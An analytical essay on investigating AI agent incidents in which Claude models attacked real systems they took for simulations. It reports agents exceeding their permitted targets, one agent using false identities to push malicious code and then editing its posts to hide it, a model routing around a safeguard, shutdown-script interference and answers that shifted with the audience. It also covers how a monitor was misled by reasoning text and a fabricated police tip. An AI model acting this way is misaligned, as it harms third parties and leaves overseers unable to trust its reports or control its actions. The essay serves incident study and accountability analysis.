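Written reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it. Anthropic ran an automated monitor, also a Claude model, over the Mythos 5 transcript. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the talk of a simulation led it to classify them as harmless. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A human investigator could make the same mistake, so reading the actions first would probably help.

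### Asking the model

Researchers question a model about a past act by cutting off the transcript at some point, inserting a message from a person and letting the model reply. This roughly reproduces what would have happened if someone had interrupted the test to ask what was going on.

Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at many points whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this in as many as 88% of its answers. Fewer than 200 actions later, the figure had dropped to about 15%, and it was near zero when the model published the package. Later, the software replaced the older part of the transcript with a summary to save space, and the figure rose back to about 40%. So the model was most likely to acknowledge the danger near the moment of decision, and became less likely to as its own account of a simulation accumulated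 in the transcript.

The agent's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers, and in 27% when researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not see. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%. It backed away from its earlier admission like this in 56% of such exchanges, and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. If the agent had a settled belief, at least some of these answers cannot have been honest reports of it.

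Other admissions are weaker evidence than they seem. Opus 4.7 told the researchers 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the real company's system. When they then asked who exactly had authorised it and whether that covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it had no permission. But that follow-up was more or less a leading question. Similarly, the research model admitted some bias in every reply to a message that had already described its uneven treatment of the evidence. These replies show that the models could see the problem once somebody pointed it out, but not that they saw it when they acted.

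Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This ranking is slightly odd after what went wrong in July, since both depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting it honestly.

### Showing the evidence to a fresh copy

Investigators can check a language model for wishful thinking by showing the same evidence to a fresh copy with no stake in the matter. Anthropic gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real, while Mythos 5 had treated 1% as real during its run. For the research model, in the period when it was debating the question, the copies judged 66% to be real and the model had treated 31% as real.

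Mythos 5 was therefore able to recognise the signs. It is harder to say whether it was unreasonable to discount them, because the fresh copies had not read a prompt saying that there was no internet. A pilot who has been told she is in a simulator will, without being biased, read a realistic instrument panel differently from a pilot who sees only a photograph of it. The copies were also directly asked a question that the original had mostly not considered. A fairer comparison would give them the original prompt as well.

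This objection explains part of the gap, but the prompt should have mattered less as contrary evidence built up over hours. Mythos 5 also never systematically tested whether the internet was real, while the research model did so at great length and then drew the wrong conclusion.

### Changing the evidence

In resampling, researchers return to one point in a recorded episode and run the model from there many times, often after editing the evidence it sees, to check whether its actions change. Ward and colleagues proposed behavioural tests that use the same logic. If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed its surroundings were simulated, weakening that belief should have made it attack less.

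When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the plan, stronger signs that the situation was real raised the proportion of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It took the next step beyond its test environment about 45% of the time either way. This is the best single piece of evidence against the July explanation, because the belief on which Anthropic had based that explanation made little difference to what the model did.

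When Anthropic added a line stating that the machine was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued with its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead. A model trying to damage real systems would have had no reason to stop. Mythos 5 seems more like a model that would accept a serious chance of harming strangers to finish an exercise, but not the certainty of it. The added line may also have worked partly as a hint about what the researchers wanted, as the line naming the explosive may have done in the earlier test of GPT-4.

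Some of the behaviour may not have had a reason in the ordinary sense. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two models it studied closely.

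In July, the research model seemed reassuring because it stopped when it recognised a real company. But when researchers reran it from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, about 94% of runs would stop within 500 actions, though they would have plenty of time to do damage first. If the chances are not independent, some runs might never stop. The stopping rate fell to zero when researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and rose to 100% when they wrote into the model's reasoning that the company was real.

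Opus 4.7 had written all along that its target was real. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because the two names matched and it could reach the company's website from the test network. Evidence that the business was years old made no difference, and it still engaged with the real system in about two-thirds of runs. A notice on the system saying access was not permitted cut this to 23%, nearly all of it reading rather than attacking, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. Its behaviour therefore depended on thinking it had permission, but it questioned that assumption in only 1.5% of reruns.

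| Model | What it wrote about its target | Effect of stronger signs of reality | What reliably stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | Little or none | A plain statement that the machine was live |
| Research model | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | It left real targets alone but looked for simulated ones | A statement in its own reasoning that the company was real |
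| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | None | A note from the operator forbidding access |

Another edit has more to do with the people who set up the test than with Claude's motives. When researchers told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. A working way to quit would probably have prevented that model's intrusion, and perhaps the one by the early Opus 4.6, which had been trying to leave.

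Resampling has its own weaknesses. The model continues from a transcript that may already contain hours of misconduct, another Claude model simulates the results of its new actions, and a third model usually grades the outcome. Comparing two versions of the same scene is more reliable than using any single percentage, because a grading error is likely to affect both versions.

Researchers had used the same technique in 2025 in a dispute over whether models resist being switched off. Palisade Research, an American non-profit, gave models maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled the shutdown script, and did so in 7 of the 100 runs in which it was told to allow the shutdown. Many people took this for self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the model had simply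 received conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. When they specified that accepting the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in their tests. Palisade then ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models and found that the wording of the instructions greatly affected the results, but that some models still interfered even when explicitly told not to. Unclear instructions therefore explain much of the original result, but not all of the later ones. The remaining cases do not establish self-preservation either, because a model that prioritised finishing the problems would also resist.

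### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model while it processes text, which could in principle reveal a belief that the model never wrote down. Anthropic used two tools. One produces a plain-English paragraph describing what a set of these numbers represents. The other measures how closely the numbers resemble those that usually come before a particular word.

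Mythos 5's chain of thought referred to a simulation at 234 of its actions. At 44 of these (19%), the first tool produced a description of the environment as real, although the chain of thought expressed no doubt that it was simulated. The second tool found traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" in 11.6% of sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% of comparable sentences. Both results are consistent with the model being less sure that it was in a simulation than its chain of thought suggested.

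Neither result is strong. The first tool sometimes produces false output, and 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often it would label a simulated system real. It also described some of the model's answers as building a justification for continuing, but the model was writing an argument that it was safe to continue, so the tool may only have been describing the text. Anthropic regards this evidence as weakly suggestive, which seems right. It would be a mistake to tell a court or an injured company that researchers had looked inside Mythos 5 and found that it knew.

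### Staging the incident again

A few incidents cannot show how often a model would do the same thing elsewhere, so Anthropic built simulated versions of them. In one, the model could finish the exercise only by going outside the permitted targets. In 82% of 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person. Two newer models did so less often, Claude Opus 5 in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

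Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated in 76% of the runs where it did serious harm. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. It never did serious harm while writing that both the computers and the people were real. The newer models did serious harm only while writing that their surroundings were fake.

The models that suspected a scene was staged were right, so their bad behaviour in it does not show that they would behave badly outside it. The software running the scenes was also trying to provoke misconduct, so the percentages are probably higher than ordinary use would produce. The comparison between models is more useful, although its results vary. When Anthropic put Opus 5 into the research model's original transcript at the point just before that model attacked its neighbours, Opus 5 almost never held back.

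Investigators can also use simulations to test theories about how training affects an agent's behaviour. Anthropic recreated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of its released models carried it out. Researchers also deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks it could cheat at, and that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs. Cheating in training can therefore produce this kind of behaviour, though Anthropic found no single cause for what Mythos 5 did.

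The investigation found two likely contributors. The first was that much of Claude's training takes place on imitation websites and applications, where concluding that nothing is real is usually correct. The second was Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5. One had been trained with extra tasks that rewarded it for accepting a legitimate obstacle and stopping. Anthropic released the other, partly because its employees found it much more usable. It now calls leaving those tasks out a mistake, and in a later experiment, more training of this kind reduced biased reasoning. For anyone assigning responsibility, Anthropic's decision may matter more than what Mythos 5 believed, because people made that decision and recorded their reasons.

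### When the targets were people

On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported similar behaviour in its own tests. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

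In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, then created several false identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. No one had told it to deceive anybody. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

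AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access to let them download tools, so the false assurance in Anthropic's prompts cannot fully explain how Mythos 5 behaves. AISI's set-up had other faults, including instructions that in some runs led the agent to believe the exercise had no legitimate solution. But the agent also behaved this way in some runs where it had everything it needed. Anthropic found that Claude never tried to hide evidence in its four incidents, but that finding supports only limited conclusions, because the same model did try to hide evidence in AISI's case.

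AISI says it cannot yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Reasoning quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* helps explain the uncertainty. The agent judged it more likely that GitHub, the website hosting the project, was "genuinely real", yet it apparently concluded that the developers were part of the test. In about a quarter of its harmful runs in Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 also concluded that the computers were real but the people were not.

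Some evidence also points to the test conditions. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that, on the same day, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into a real website during an Irregular test because the site had the same name as the fictional target. Two companies' models made nearly the same mistake, so a fault specific to Claude probably doesn't fully explain what Opus 4.7 did.

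### The records and who holds them

Anthropic ran nearly all the experiments on Claude's motives itself. It has signed an agreement for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. In late November 2026, METR's list of updates contained no findings from this investigation, though the list also leaves out METR's investigation of OpenAI.

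That earlier investigation shows how much an outsider depends on the company. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack on Hugging Face. They could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away, according to passages quoted in an online discussion of the METR report. Without access to the model, investigators cannot resample it or show the evidence to a fresh copy. The researchers also had too many transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models to read them, although GPT-5.6 Sol had played a minor part in the attack. In one case, the AI reader's summary did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

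Companies may also control what investigators can publish. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned a different subject, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this protected information that could help its competitors. Anthropic has been more open about Mythos 5, whose transcript anyone can now read.

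An investigator who wants to repeat the work described above needs at least four kinds of record:

- The complete log: every input, every command and its result, the chain of thought, and any point at which software shortened the transcript.
- The prompts and the operator's instructions, including earlier drafts. A sentence claiming that there was no internet, and the absence of one setting limits, both mattered in Anthropic's case.
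- The exact version of the model, preserved so that it can run again. Even a closely related version may behave differently.
- The configuration: what the agent could reach, which safeguards were off, and whether the command for stopping worked.

The agent should not be able to alter any of these records. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should treat logging tools as critical to security, because AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. In July it had urged AI companies to log serious incidents systematically and open the worst to outside investigation, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

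Different parties usually hold these records. The developer has the model and its training history. The operator has its own instructions, the configuration and often the logs, while the user may have only one side of a conversation. In the Claude incidents, Anthropic held most of the evidence and Irregular held some. With a robot, the manufacturer or the venue may have the running logs, which is why the mother in Xiangyang had to ask the company for them.

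The injured party generally has the least evidence of why an agent acted. Neither of the first two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the intrusion. Their server logs might have recorded it, but not the reason for it. They would have needed Anthropic's cooperation or a court order to find that out.

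## Mistaken belief, recklessness and wilful blindness

Suppose one of the organisations that Claude broke into gets hold of the full transcript and finds that Claude kept describing the organisation's servers as part of a simulation. Anthropic could argue that Claude had made an honest mistake. People accused of harming others have long made the same argument, and it works better for some mistakes than for others.

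### Honest mistakes and convenient ones

A guest leaving a party picks up a black coat that looks like hers and goes home in it. She hasn't stolen it, because theft requires an intention to take someone else's property and she thought the coat was her own. Lawyers call this a mistake of fact, and it excuses her because she lacked the state of mind the crime requires. If her own coat is red, the mistake was unreasonable. She still isn't a thief if she really believed the coat was hers, but she was careless, and a jury may doubt that she believed it.

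A mistaken belief also excuses only what it would have justified if true. The Model Penal Code is a draft criminal code that the American Law Institute published in 1962, and many US states have borrowed from it. Under the Code, a mistake is no defence for someone who would have been guilty of another crime if he had been right about the facts. For example, a man who breaks into a house to steal is still guilty of burglary if he thought it was a shop.

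A mistaken belief can be both sincere and convenient. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He doubts that it is safe, but he reminds himself that it has survived many storms and that Providence will look after the families on board. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. His sincerity clears him of lying, but Clifford still held him guilty of the deaths because he had no right to believe the ship was safe on the evidence he had.

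### Recklessness and wilful blindness

Under section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code, a person is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation. A surgeon who takes a substantial risk with good reason isn't reckless. A person is negligent if he should have been aware of the risk but wasn't. If two drivers each hit a cyclist at the same blind corner and at the same speed, the one who thought of cyclists and drove on is reckless, while the one who never thought of them is negligent.

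This gives people a reason not to find things out. Courts respond with the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats someone who avoided knowing a fact as if he had known it. The leading American case is *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, bought a deep fryer made by SEB, a French firm, and copied everything but the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him about the copying. The Supreme Court held that a wilfully blind defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. It rejected the lower court's test of deliberate indifference to a known risk as too weak, but found that Pentalpha met the stricter test anyway.

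### Ignorance that is someone's own fault

Lawyers can stop at these definitions, but philosophers want to know why anyone is to blame for what he did in ignorance. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), Holly Smith describes a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He didn't know of the danger, but he would have known if he had read his medical journal. Smith traces his fault to the earlier choice not to read it, which she calls a benighting act. Another doctor may have skipped the same journal but never treated such a baby. It is hard to say whether the first doctor is to blame for the damage to the baby's eyes or only, like the second, for not reading the journal.

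Gideon Rosen turned this kind of tracing into an argument for doubting blame in general, in two papers of 2003 and 2004:

1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame for it only if he is to blame for being ignorant.
2. He is to blame for being ignorant only if the ignorance came from an earlier failure, such as not checking, for which he is to blame.
3. If he didn't know that the earlier failure was wrong either, the first two steps apply to that failure too.

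The chain must therefore end in something he did knowing it was wrong, and Rosen thinks we can rarely be confident that it does.

Most critics reject the first step. Angela Smith gives the example of forgetting a close friend's birthday. Nobody chooses to forget, and the lapse may not trace back to any earlier choice, but the friend is hurt because people tend to remember what matters to them. On this view the fault is caring too little, and the ignorance is a symptom. George Sher gives a counterexample in which a woman leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school, gets caught up in a long argument with the staff, and forgets the dog. She loves the dog, and most people blame her anyway. So caring too little explains many cases of culpable ignorance, though not all.

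Tracing an AI agent's ignorance back to an earlier choice usually leads to a person within a step or two, because someone else wrote the prompt that started its run and someone else's training gave it its habits. A doctor's ignorance, by contrast, can be traced through his own past.

The tests also need different evidence:

| Test | What it requires about the agent's inner state | What conduct alone can show |
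|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | What the agent believed | Whether it acted as it would if it believed that |
| Recklessness | Awareness of the risk | That it carried on past clear warnings |
| Wilful blindness | Belief that the fact was highly probable, and a purpose of not finding out | That it passed over an easy check |
| Negligence | Nothing | Whether a careful person would have done the same |
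| Caring too little | How much weight it gave to other people | Whether it changes course when more is at stake for them |

### Three agents that got it wrong

Of the three Claude models Anthropic studied closely, Mythos 5 behaved most like the shipowner. When the real package library put up a barrier against bots, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". One step later it had persuaded itself otherwise. It then looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which Anthropic points out is unlikely to be part of a hacking exercise.

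Anthropic called this assessment of the situation negligent as well as biased. Negligence is the easiest finding to defend, since it rests on the evidence Mythos 5 had and the checks it never ran. Recklessness is harder to establish. In one rerun with stronger signs that the situation was real, the model wrote "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless", which would be strong evidence of recklessness if a person had written it. Its own estimate of a 5% chance that the target was real would also be enough to show recklessness, just as a hunter should not fire at a shape in the bushes that he thinks has a 5% chance of being a person. But the model's answers changed with the way researchers asked, so they can't prove what it was aware of when it acted.

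Wilful blindness describes this case poorly, because five per cent is not a high probability and failing to run a test is not the same as taking steps to avoid one. Mythos 5 noted five times that its next move would work whether the internet was real or simulated. None of those moves was itself harmful, but the remarks suggest that it was indifferent to whether the internet was real, rather than afraid to find out.

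The research model spent about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) checking whether its internet was real, and the evidence was mixed. The security certificates were genuine, but a well-known public storage site was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. When Anthropic reran this part of the run, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. Someone who investigates and convinces himself that there is no danger isn't reckless under the Code, because he no longer thinks he is taking a risk. He may still be negligent if he weighed the evidence unfairly, as this model did.

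Its next step is harder to defend. It mistook the neighbouring machines for targets set up for other contestants and attacked them. Even if it had been right, contestants are probably not allowed to break into each other's machines, so the mistake excuses only part of what it did.

Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real, and described the 433 people in the company's database as real users, but it was mistaken about whether it had permission. When researchers asked it what the system was, it estimated on average a 25% chance that the company had nothing to do with the exercise. A person who thought that and carried on would be reckless by any standard. But Opus 4.7 had almost never raised that question itself, and under the Code someone who never thinks of a risk is at most negligent.

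The theory that fault lies in caring too little works better here. Suppose a locksmith sent to open the Millers' house opens the first door with "Miller" on it and steps over the children's shoes. He never thought about the owners, but his actions show how little they matter to him. Opus 4.7 did stop when someone told it that access was forbidden, which counts in its favour. But even if the company had agreed to take part, that would hardly have entitled the model to delete a customer's account and download customers' chats.

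### Whether a model can be reckless

One objection is that a model can't consciously disregard anything, or at least that nobody has shown it can. Anthropic uses "reckless" more loosely, to describe only a tendency. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats both of Anthropic's terms, "recklessness" and "biased reasoning", as behavioural claims. Anthropic also admits that its own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Because "reckless" implies so much blame, using it could also draw attention away from the people who left the network open. The Next Web located the main problem there, in the supply chain for tests.

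Engineers use the term "metal fatigue" to predict when a bridge will crack, without supposing that the bridge is tired. "Recklessness" can likewise be worth keeping if it helps predict what a model will do. It works fairly well for Mythos 5, which did serious harm in most of the simulated hacking exercises and also tried to get out of its permitted environment in 59% of runs involving ordinary software work. It works less well for other models, because it seems to cover at least two tendencies that don't always occur together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of the software runs but did serious harm in only 27% of the hacking exercises. Mythos 5.1 never tried to get out but did serious harm in about a third of the hacking exercises.

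Finer distinctions are more useful for control. Anthropic tested how the models would have reacted to a safeguard that vets each action and blocks dangerous ones. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up on the real company after a block, whereas Mythos 5 often tried a similar action by another route. The safeguard would have blocked only 7% of the research model's actions, so it might not have prevented the harm. An operator can use these results to choose safeguards without deciding whether any model consciously disregarded a risk, which a court would have to decide to determine whether somebody was reckless in the Code's sense.

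### The false police tip

A smaller incident that involved no hacking also tests these ideas. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form about an unsolved homicide on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police website. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message. Haiku 4.5 wrote that it might have information and added, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" around a street named on the page. The website gave no description of the killer. Haiku 4.5 ended by asking the police to get in touch, but left the name and contact fields empty.

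The tip named no suspect. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who found it only after Anthropic told them. If a detective had read it, it could have wasted hours of work and given a grieving family false hope.

Anthropic had set Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The company thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, though it says further analysis may change its view. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates this case and the others Anthropic disclosed that day as far less severe than the summer's intrusions. It attributes most of that day's cases to persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task.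 Persistence doesn't explain the tip well, because nothing was blocking the model.

The example-content explanation is plausible, and a witness who asks for a call but leaves no number does look like filler text, but this explanation concerns only the model's purpose. Haiku 4.5 can't have been honestly mistaken about what it remembered, since it had never been on that street. It could be excused only if it was mistaken about where the text would go. A writing teacher does nothing wrong by making up a sample tip on a whiteboard, but submitting that tip through the police form would be a very different act.

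Whether Haiku 4.5 was reckless depends on whether it was aware that an officer might read the tip. It could have been trying to produce examples in either case. Researchers could rerun the episode with a line on the page stating that detectives read every submission. If the model still pressed the button, that would show that the prospect of misleading the police mattered little to it. Judging negligence doesn't require this experiment, because any careful person would realise that a police tip form goes to the police.

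### What the operator should have foreseen

Anthropic's own conduct is easier to judge. It had told Haiku 4.5 never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out sending forms. Forms are one of the main ways web pages take input from visitors, so an agent performing tasks on random pages was bound to meet some. According to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, Anthropic's agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, none of which was processed. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, ten weeks after the model sent it, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

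An operator who tells an agent that it has no internet access, as in the hacking tests, removes its main reason to be careful, so safety then depends on that statement being true. The same problem arose on the set of *Rust* in 2021. According to a police affidavit, an assistant director announced that a revolver was "cold", meaning that it held no live rounds, shortly before it went off and killed the cinematographer. He later pleaded no contest to negligent use of a deadly weapon.

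Anthropic and Irregular also made a mistake of fact, and not a very reasonable one, in thinking the environment was sealed. Testing the machine where the agent started would not have been enough, because the research model got out through the machines it was supposed to attack. But taking over those machines was the purpose of the exercise, so someone should have checked what the agent could reach from them.

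Anthropic had some warning, even if nobody could have predicted that an agent would decide the entire internet was a replica. During training, Mythos 5 had used a colleague's credit card without clear permission, reasoning that it was in a sandbox. It was right about the sandbox, but Anthropic could have noticed the habit of reasoning this way. Anthropic admits that it had not been tracking biased reasoning closely, and had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

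AISI can't plead the same mistake, because it knew the model could reach real targets. It had opened the internet connection on purpose and run Mythos 5 without its usual safeguards, and the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Whether AISI was reckless depends on how likely it thought such behaviour was, and on whether letting agents download tools justified the risk. AISI allowed open access as standard practice at the time but has since stopped.

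Operators who give an agent the same assurance can now learn from these incidents. If a manager suspects that a test network is open and tells the staff not to look, the manager meets both conditions in *Global-Tech*, and an investigator can prove it with emails and witnesses.

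## Whether the agent itself can be blamed

If a manager tells staff not to check a test network and an agent escapes from it, the manager is an obvious person to blame for what the agent does next. Blaming the agent as well is far more contentious. Many philosophers think it makes no more sense than blaming a traffic jam, while others think a machine could in principle deserve blame as a person does.

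### Control, knowledge and reasons

Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually held that people are responsible only for acts that they control and knowingly perform. If a gale blows a man into a passer-by, he has no control over where he lands. A nurse who injects a drug from a mislabelled vial doesn't know what she is giving, so she deserves blame only if she should have checked.

Most modern accounts of responsibility require the capacity to respond to moral reasons, as well as control and knowledge. Few parents blame a toddler who pulls a cat's tail as they would blame a ten-year-old. She controls her hand and may know that the cat will howl, but she can't yet treat its pain as a reason to stop. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who gave the best-known version of this view in 1998, split the capacity into recognising reasons and acting on them. Someone who has the capacity but ignores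 a reason he could have acted on is still responsible.

A robot replaying a stored kick meets none of these conditions. The Claude models that broke into strangers' systems are harder to classify, because they chose their own routes and sometimes changed course. Resampling tests fairly directly whether they responded to reasons. Signs that their targets were real did little to stop Mythos 5 or Opus 4.7, but a plain statement or a direct order could.

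Avoiding harm only when told to is closer to obedience than to conscience. But responding badly to reasons does not excuse anyone who could have done better. A soldier who spares civilians only when an officer tells him to is still responsible for the ones he shoots.

### Attributability, answerability and accountability

Gary Watson distinguished two kinds of responsibility, attributability and accountability, in 1996, and David Shoemaker later added a third, answerability. Suppose a landlord evicts a sick tenant in January. The eviction is attributable to him if it reflects his values, in which case people can fairly call him callous. He is answerable for it if others can ask him to defend his judgement, for example by explaining why he didn't wait until spring. He is accountable if the tenant can fairly resent him and demand that he make up for it. For Shoemaker, accountability depends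 on being able to take other people's interests to heart.

Attributability is the standard an AI agent could most easily meet. Mythos 5 kept pressing on in rerun after rerun, and it makes sense to call that tendency careless. It is less clear what the tendency belongs to. Thousands of copies of a model may be running when one of them breaks into a server, and that copy's run may be over before anyone notices. The trained model is the best candidate, since its other copies will show the same tendency. But if the model was playing a villain at a user's request, the callousness may belong only to the character.

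A language model can be partly answerable for what it does. It will answer questions about why it acted, and may revise its view when someone points out a flaw. But a person's answer matters because it usually has some connection to the thinking behind the act. Mythos 5 gave different answers depending on who it thought would read them, and nobody has shown which, if any, described its reasons.

The philosophical dispute is mainly about accountability. Someone can call an agent careless without thinking that it deserves resentment or owes anybody anything.

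### Evil without a mind

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders gave the most permissive account of machine moral agency in 2004. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent is a system that interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so.
2. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil.
3. Some software meets both conditions without having a mind.
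4. So some mindless software is a moral agent.

Floridi and Sanders call an artificial agent accountable for a harm if the agent was its source, and responsible only if the agent also had the right intentional states. This is a much weaker sense of "accountable" than Watson's or Shoemaker's. Engineers can therefore repair, isolate or delete a harmful program without settling what it thought.

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, objects that morality is about evaluation, so anything that is a moral agent must be open to being judged responsible for what it does. She adds that tornadoes operate without human help, yet nobody considers them agents. Floridi and Sanders can reply that a tornado doesn't learn or change its own rules, but they have less of an answer to her main objection. Their account is a sensible guide to what to switch off, but being the source of a harm only means causing it,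 and that is also true of the marksman who unknowingly holds the live bullet.

### Moral entities but not moral agents

Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computers belong in the moral world without being agents in it:

1. A moral agent must act on intentions that arise from its own freedom.
2. A computer's behaviour has a purpose, but the purpose comes from the people who design it and the people who use it.
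3. So a computer is not a moral agent.
4. Yet it isn't morally neutral like a rock, because its designers' purposes remain at work in it when they are absent. It is a moral entity.

A landmine fits this description well. It has no intentions, but years after a war it still does what somebody built it to do.

Johnson's argument fits trained models less well, because they acquire tendencies that nobody chose. No one at Anthropic or Irregular wanted Mythos 5 to publish a booby-trapped package. Johnson's defenders can reply that unpredictability isn't freedom, since a machine that throws dice is unpredictable too. They can add that people chose to train and release a system whose behaviour they couldn't fully foresee. That is a good reason to hold those people responsible, but it doesn't support the claim that a machine's purposes come from its designers and users, since they can't have supplied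 a purpose they didn't have. Her argument then depends on the claim about freedom. People also owe many of their aims to genes and parents they didn't choose, so a defender needs to explain what freedom people have that a trained model lacks.

### Whether blame requires feeling

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no inner experience. Véliz asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. She thinks not, and that the same reasoning applies to algorithms:

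1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Acting for moral reasons requires understanding what it is to hurt or help someone.
3. That understanding requires sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain.
4. Algorithms are not sentient.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

In one of Véliz's examples, a woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it has responded to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. Likewise, a robot may offer to carry a person's shopping, but she thinks the strain in the person's arms is only an instruction to it. She describes values as "items on a list" for a system that feels nothing.

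Some of Véliz's supporting claims are out of date. For example, she wrote that one can't persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, only program it. People now routinely redirect AI agents by writing to them in ordinary language, and a note from the operator was enough to stop Opus 4.7. Véliz could answer that the note was just another instruction. But if the same words are a reason for a person and an instruction for a machine, the difference has to lie in feeling, so this answer would assume what her argument was meant to establish.

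Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, gives the fullest reply. She imagines a team building a robot with every capacity that moral agency needs except consciousness, and argues that it would lack nothing essential to moral agency. The robot could have beliefs, desires and intentions, because most theories of these states don't require them to feel like anything. It could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. It would lack only the knowledge of how pain feels, and Semler thinks it would still know its obligations.

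Semler also doubts that moral understanding depends on feeling in the way Véliz claims. People understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though they have no idea what suffering is like for an octopus. Someone who has only ever been ordinarily sad can't claim to understand depression because of it. Véliz anticipated part of this objection. She accepts that a person who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, and claims only that some acquaintance with pleasure and pain is necessary. Semler aims to shift the burden of proof, and she admits that the people in her examples are all conscious and lack just one particular experience, and that no existing entity has moral understanding without consciousness.

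Both sides cite psychopaths as evidence. Véliz argues that they show people can be highly intelligent and still unable to appreciate morality because they lack remorse and sympathy. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or that their trouble may come from other defects in how they govern themselves.

Semler seems right that a non-conscious moral agent is conceivable, but that does little to show that any current agent is one. Her robot understands moral reasons and can apply them in new situations, whereas Mythos 5 often stopped following a reminder of its limits after a few turns.

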